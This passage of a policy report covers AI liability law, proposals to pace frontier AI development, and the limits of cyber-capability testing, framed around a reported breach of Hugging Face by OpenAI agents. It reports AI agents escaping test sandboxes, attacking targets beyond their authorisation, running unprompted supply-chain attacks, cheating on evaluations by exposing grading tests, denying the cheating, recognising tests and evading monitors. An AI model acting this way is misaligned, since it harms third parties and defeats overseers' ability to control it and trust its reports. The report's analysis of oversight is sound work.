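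Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. It had said it would not file a criminal complaint, according to Security.NL's *Amerikaanse staten onderzoeken hack van Hugging Face door OpenAI*. A victim may have good commercial reasons not to sue a leading company in its own industry. If many victims decide the same way, developers will pay for much less harm than they cause.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the largest case. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he challenges.

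California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The warnings OpenAI's staff saw in May and June support that description. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. OpenAI has a fair point about being singled out, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed break-ins, but this does little to show that it took reasonable care.

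According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. For 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but the total would be much larger if the court counted every customer the company had misled. An order to change OpenAI's practices would likely matter more. A judge who told the company how to isolate and monitor its tests would in effect be regulating it, but the rules would bind only OpenAI.

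No court has yet ruled on any of these claims. The officials bringing them don't seem to think lawsuits are enough. Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* reports that 23 state attorneys general, including California's, told congressional leaders that they were using existing state laws but that federal oversight was "urgently needed to prevent future disasters".

### The AI LEAD Act

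The AI LEAD Act, which the Democrat Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would remove several of the obstacles. Its sponsors were mainly concerned about chatbots that had harmed teenagers, but U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) covers AI systems of almost every kind. A victim could win by proving that the harm resulted from any of the following:

- the developer's failure to take reasonable care in designing the system;
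- its failure to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
- the system's failure to match an express promise;
- a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The last of these is strict liability. It covers foreseeable misuse, so a developer couldn't escape liability just by blaming a criminal. Financial losses would count as harm. The bill would also ban contract terms that waive victims' rights or unreasonably limit liability, and would treat a model's unexpected skills as part of its design. If a developer broke a safety law, its product would automatically count as defective with respect to the risk that law addressed, though a developer that obeyed the law could still lose in court.

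The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier, so it could cover the breaches of 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) warns that this could raise questions of due process and fairness.

The bill would still fit the Hugging Face breach poorly. A victim has to show that the system was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI never sold or distributed the prototype that did most of the hacking. The bill's list of who may sue also includes attorneys general and individuals but no companies, although one of its headings refers to dealing with harm to businesses. Hugging Face might therefore have to rely on an attorney general to sue. Congress could solve both problems by covering models in testing and adding companies to the list.

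In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced, and the bill will lapse with the current Congress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that he opposes giving AI companies a "liability exemption", which he said they were asking for, but that does not mean he supports a new right to sue.

### California's SB 813

An early version of California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have given developers that passed an independent safety assessment some protection from injury claims. Supporters of this idea expect it to persuade companies to undergo audits voluntarily. But an easy audit could leave victims without compensation.

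By July 2026 the bill before legislators no longer contained the safe harbour but included a state commission to write safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Governor Newsom signed a slimmer version, without the commission, on 9 September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising independent verification organisations, but does not require developers to hire one.

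In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the law treats an audit that followed a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can cite a good audit as evidence of reasonable care, and a victim can cite audit warnings that the developer ignored. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make anyone liable. This gives companies, especially careful ones, a modest reason to seek an audit.

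### Liability in the European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who allege fault therefore still depend on national laws, which differ between member states.

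The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further in some ways. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove a defect, harm and the link between them, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. A company can't reduce what it owes because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

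However, the directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or lost data. It excludes property and data used solely for work. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim against the developer, but the hospital couldn't claim for its lost income. The patient would have to show that the model was defective, and courts haven't decided whether a model counts as defective if a determined attacker can jailbreak it. The directive probably wouldn't cover a prototype that a company only tests internally.

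### Open-weight and small developers

Critics fear that liability will deter the developers who can least afford lawyers. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, claims that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The AI LEAD Act covers companies of any size, and even a small company that wins a case has to pay for its defence.

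The argument is strongest for open-weight models. Developers often give these models away, so they receive little of the benefit but would have to pay for the harm. For example, if fear of lawsuits had kept GLM-5.2 off the internet, Hugging Face would not have had the model it used to investigate the attack.

The AI LEAD Act exempts open-weight developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by somebody else's substantial modification, but only if they neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. People routinely retrain open-weight models to remove their safeguards, so a court could easily find that the developer should have anticipated this and does not qualify for the exemption.

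Foreign developers pose another difficulty. The Act would forbid them to deploy a system in the United States without appointing an agent there to receive lawsuits, but it couldn't retrieve copies that Americans had already downloaded. If a court can't reach the developer, the victim can instead sue the business that used the model. A clinic that ran a free Chinese model could then owe whatever the developer would have owed, which might push the clinic towards a more expensive American model.

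Lawmakers can reduce these effects without exempting everyone. The EU's directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An American law could apply strict liability and compulsory insurance only to developers whose models pass a stated level of hacking ability, and hold all others to a standard of reasonable care. Small developers would then face the stricter rules only if they released a very capable model. Their size would be a poor reason to exempt them in that case, because small companies are the least able to pay for the damage if a model causes a disaster.

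## The case for slowing development itself

Supporters of slowing development think that courts and most proposed reviews act too late, because a model can become dangerous while its developer is still training or testing it. Courts act after the harm, and most proposed reviews begin when a developer wants to release a model. The problems that led to the Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's training runs, and an unreleased prototype did most of the hacking. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

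AI systems now also help build their successors, which leaves people less time to study each model before the next one arrives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that this has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's agents, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't derive this scenario from measurements.

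Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything. Researchers would have had little to study then, but they have plenty in current models. He believes that if developers spend the time on alignment (making models behave as intended), even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, though nobody knows how much a year of that research would improve safety.

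### What the supporters ask for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It urges the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories reportedly included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) puts the total at 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

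The signatories were therefore asking for the means to slow down if necessary, which people could support whether or not they wanted to slow down now. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues for preparing early because governments that wait for an emergency may fail to coordinate or may have to use much worse methods.

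Amodei's September essay goes further, with three steps that need not follow in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

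Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei warns that parts of the second are legally difficult without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. According to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026), Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Neither committed his company to a particular speed.

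Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns the idea into five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them:

- developers would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as at release;
- a government body or an accredited outsider would test and audit models, and officials could stop the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk;
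- developers would have to admit embedded evaluators;
- after a large advance in capability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait;
- officials could block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security fell short of the standard for its capabilities.

Only the waiting period sets a speed limit. If it delayed every generation of models by the full 90 days, the delays would add up to a year after about four generations, or about six at 60 days. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. The power to stop training could delay development much longer, depending on how often officials used it.

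The waiting period would also have done nothing about the Hugging Face breach, because the agents there were taking a hacking test, not building a new model. The principles on internal use fit that case better.

### Calls for a full halt

Others want development to stop. A March 2023 open letter asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk, but the leading developers did not pause. In October 2025, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

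Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The nearest proposal with political backing in Congress is a moratorium on new data centres. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) described it in July as "going mainstream" among House Democrats. A moratorium would limit the computing power available for training, but also the computing power available to hospitals and banks that use AI. Many of its supporters care more about electricity bills than about hacking.

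### What the companies have paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026.

| Measure | Trigger | Scope | Length and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face breach, and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold after that |
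| Anthropic, August | Followed its own test breaches | Outside cyber tests; riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days; ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Planned public release in October | Shelved |
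| Anthropic, November | No particular incident; the company wanted better security and alignment | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks; start now planned for January 2027 |

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, so it can also learn to get the reward by cheating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the August pause to attack its own research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not halt all research during the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that on 20 July the company had also shut down a service it used for training, because agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

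The September pause was wider. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, the date given in earlier reports, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape that caused it to 2 September. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found several ways to reach the internet. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used web compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and barred internet access before resuming training.

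This is good evidence that a short pause can make a company's tests safer, but weaker evidence about a slowdown of a year or two. The longer slowdown would have to produce advances in alignment, which are harder to achieve than software patches. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research separately found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

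OpenAI held back a product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal made the decision public, and Reuters relayed its report on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI does not appear to have released the model since. Anthropic described its August measures itself, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to Mynavi News, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It will postpone pretraining again if it isn't satisfied by January. It is also testing a 14-day version of its proposed waiting period, with an exemption for safety and security research.

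Sales continued despite this. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November, before Anthropic paused further general releases of frontier models.

### The case against slowing

President Trump objects that the United States is in a race. He responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

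Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that AI companies didn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's delay of a Muse model. If each company holds back a model when it finds a problem, none has to wait for a rival to fix its model. But this works only if every company looks for problems and is willing to lose sales over them.

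Critics also say a coordinated slowdown would benefit the companies already in the lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, calls Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) sets out his two complaints, that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials with the power to stop a model, and that companies able to afford large legal teams would end up writing the rules. Amodei's financial interest adds to the suspicion, since Anthropic was preparing to go public when he wrote the first essay.

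How much a slowdown would protect the current leaders depends on its design. A freeze on all training would preserve the current ranking of competitors. A waiting period only for models that advanced the frontier would let weaker competitors catch up, although any competitor that took the lead would then have to wait too.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar charge about countries, describing Amodei's essay in a passage quoted by Alberto as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety, so Chinese officials have some reason to doubt that the slowdown would be mutual. Mowshowitz makes the opposite objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calling the standard of safety that Anthropic wants others to match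 "woefully inadequate".

### Why slowing alone gains little

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, and score the results out of four:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 for each | 1 for the company, 4 for the rival |
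| Company races | 4 for the company, 1 for the rival | 2 for each |

Whatever the rival does, the company scores one point more by racing. Both therefore race and score 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had slowed down. A penalty for racing solves this only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds one point. The penalty must therefore exceed 2 points if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 points if they catch a tenth.

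The example leaves out the harm a developer can do to itself. A company that expects its next test to end in a break-in and a lawsuit has reason to pause even if its rivals don't, which helps explain OpenAI's pauses. A company that slows down by itself can prevent its own accidents, but it doesn't make its rivals' models safer. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

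Countries face the same problem. If the United States slowed down alone, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up, and American defenders would still have to deal with whatever those developers released.

### What a joint slowdown would have to verify

Within one country, embedded evaluators could do much of the checking. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators could see whether a company had started a training run early or used a new model before the waiting period ended. To be reliable, they would also need the right to check repairs and to report violations without the company's consent.

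It is harder to check whether another country is keeping an agreement to slow development. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model's parameters, that developers keep records so inspectors can confirm how training produced those parameters, and that governments track chip sales so nobody can build up a hidden stock. Both countries would have to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable technology, or find a way to prove compliance without revealing it.

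Inspectors could check a cap on computing power by counting chips and hours, but the cap would become less effective as developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computing. A waiting period avoids that problem but requires inspectors to know what a company's researchers are using a finished model for.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), include no limit on development. They are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence".

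Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on basic AI safety rules. Chinese state media describe something weaker than an agreement. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication about AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

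The warning channel also depends on work each country has yet to do at home. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which are serious enough to pass on. The United States has no such federal law. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, neither government would have had to tell the other about the Hugging Face breach.

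## Whether tests can identify a dangerous model

Most of the proposed rules depend on someone being able to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Under Josh Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would have at most 60 days to do this, and under Anthropic's draft a judge might have only hours. Lawsuits and incident reports depend less on this ability because they respond to events that have already happened.

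The NSA keeps its benchmark secret, so most public evidence on how well such tests work comes from developers, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often gets access to models before launch.

### The main kinds of test

The simplest tests give a model one flawed system and a hidden flag to retrieve from it, as ExploitGym did. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion requires dozens of connected steps.

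Irregular, the firm that supplied the environment for Anthropic's misconfigured tests, sets harder tasks on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and exploited several zero-days that Sol hadn't found. But most of the medium and hard tasks remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top difficulty class.

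Tests on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, come closer to a full attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first surveying a company's network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. In May a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI post that Shah (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

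AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counted 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

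The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

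Other tests measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR researchers, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a job that takes a skilled person ten hours. METR's tasks mostly involve programming, so the horizon is only an indirect measure of hacking ability.

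In the last kind of test, testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 20 attempts on Astra would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI may notice and block the account. But a refusal rate for single requests is weak evidence of whether a patient attacker will succeed.

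### What a model does unasked

A test of skill can't show whether a model will stay within its instructions. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

AISI's results suggest the opposite. It ran an early version of Astra with OpenAI's classifiers off and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on simulated targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain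 Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI described independent findings of this kind in its system card but left them out of its launch announcement. Socket is a security vendor, so it has an interest in publicising such attacks.

Both sets of results could be accurate, because the tests set different tasks. AISI also counted completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater skill at completing the attacks it started. But a reviewer who had seen only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra was much safer than the other model, and would have concluded the opposite from AISI's test alone.

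### How cheating changes a score

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In some tasks, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

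| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. If a law required a review of every model with a horizon above 50 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but would need a review under the other two.

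The usual method of giving no credit for cheating makes sense for measuring programming ability, because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the work. But in a hacking review, it could hide the ability officials are looking for, since breaking into the grading system is a form of hacking. A reviewer should probably record cheating as a separate result instead of letting it raise or lower a single score.

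METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It relied partly on the general trend and partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, which had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its private information. METR says OpenAI didn't change METR's conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A mandatory review would need to give its testers better access and the right to publish.

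### Ability that testers fail to draw out

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. On The Last Ones, AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker with a bigger budget might do better. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models behaved in ways AISI hadn't seen before.

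Better tools or a person guiding the model could also raise the score. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, although the GTG-1002 group used Claude this way. A review that tests only what a model can do alone could miss much of the danger from misuse.

Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Besides giving the models a head start, AISI had to turn off one of Windows' security features in Zero Energy because it didn't work well in the simulation. These faults make it hard to say how the models would perform against a properly configured network of the same design. They matter less to the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time.

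### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse at a dangerous task. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment at some length. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card reports more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The card also reports that, in some tests, the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

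Testers can't rely on a model to admit that it cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models AISI tested cheated on hacking tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. OpenAI has acknowledged that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

This makes a good result hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Three months later, Astra scored a perfect 0 per cent on OpenAI's test. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or Astra may have recognised a test modelled on a famous incident. METR says testing before release can't settle such questions without deep access to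 the developer's internal systems.

An examiner with that access could compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary work inside the company, where there are fewer signs of a test. Amodei's embedded evaluators could make this comparison, but a reviewer who sees only the finished model for 30 days could not.

### Safeguards and ability tested apart

OpenAI explains in its account of outside cyber tests that AISI switches off a model's classifiers to find out what the model can do without them. The Zero Energy results therefore don't describe the version of Astra that the public uses. They apply to Astra if someone steals its parameters, and they are a fair guide to how it behaves in tests inside the company, where developers often switch the safeguards off too.

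For a public release, a reviewer needs to know how a model's ability and safeguards work together, which separate scores for each don't show. A model could refuse nearly every openly malicious request and still do most of the work for a group like GTG-1002, which disguised its requests. A more informative test would give skilled attackers the guarded model and a fixed number of days, then measure how far they get through a simulated network.

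That result would also go out of date. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it saw GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol become less resistant to jailbreaks, and then adjusted what they refuse. People can find new bypasses after a release, as happened with Fable 5. A review can give a fairly lasting measure of a model's ability, but reviewers have to keep checking the safeguards after release.

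### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test that every new model passes can no longer show which model is the most dangerous. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI says Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, another hacking test.

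AISI has had to revise its forecasts repeatedly. In November 2025 it estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend implied. AISI didn't know whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

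Testers can still write harder tasks. Irregular's top class of tasks remains unsolved, and METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). A law that names a particular test could be obsolete before it takes effect, so it would be better to let an agency replace the tests every few months.

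### Compute, revenue or measured ability

A law that requires testing has to define which models need it. Most American laws and bills define them by computing power, often combined with the developer's revenue, while OpenAI's Critical level and the June executive order depend on what a model can do.

| Trigger | A model it would wrongly include | A model it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | Grok 3, from early 2025 | Probably Kimi K2.7 |
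| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcriber | An equal of Astra from a new company |
| A stated score on a hacking test | A weaker model that benefits from a faulty test | The April version of Mythos Preview, if the test were AISI's second range |

Developers can estimate the computing power needed to train a model before they start, and outsiders can check the figure to some extent, but it is a poor guide to the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used well over 10^26 operations to train Grok 3 in early 2025, when no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges.

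The American threshold may also err in the opposite direction by missing Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws as Fable 5, according to Anthropic. Its developer, Moonshot AI, said it trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion parameters active at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so K2 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. The threshold would miss K2.7 unless Moonshot used more than 30 times as much computation to train it.

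Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply, but it has little to do with how dangerous their models are. The state laws therefore combine it with computing power, which excludes Whisper. The AI Kill Switch Act can be read as testing each model's own earnings. That test would be worse, and would have missed even GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

Measured ability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but a rule based on it is subject to all the errors of testing. Mythos Preview couldn't finish AISI's second range in April, and a newer version finished it in May. A developer also learns only after training whether the rule covers its model.

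The triggers work better in sequence. Officials could use a low computing threshold to decide which models need a short test, then use the result to decide which need a full review. To catch models like Kimi, they would also need the power to test any model that showed signs of unusual hacking ability, regardless of how much computing was used to train it. They could test a foreign open-weight model only after it was published.

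### False alarms and misses

Even a fairly accurate test raises many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose officials test 1,000 models, and the test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. These rates are invented, since nobody appears to have measured them for real tests.

Let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and *f* the share of safe models that it flags. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

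| Assumptions | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of models are dangerous | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% are dangerous | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| 1% are dangerous; a stricter test flags 60% of them and 2% of safe models | 6 | 4 | 20 | 23% |
| 30% are dangerous | 240 | 60 | 70 | 77% |
| 5% are dangerous; a second, independent test must agree | 32 | 18 | About 10 | 77% |

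When 1 per cent of models are dangerous, officials hold back about 12 safe models for each dangerous one they catch. This could still be worthwhile if each delay is short and the dangerous model would have done enormous damage. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a model removes most false alarms but doubles the number of dangerous models missed, from two to four.

The table overstates the benefit of adding a second test. A model that recognised the first test would probably recognise the second, so both would often give the same wrong result.

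The share of tested models that are dangerous depends largely on which models officials choose to test. If they tested every chatbot update, the share would be tiny. Among the strongest models, it may already be high. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical cyber level and has since placed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol there too. A review limited to the strongest models would raise fewer false alarms for each dangerous model it caught, and its main problem would be the dangerous models that passed.

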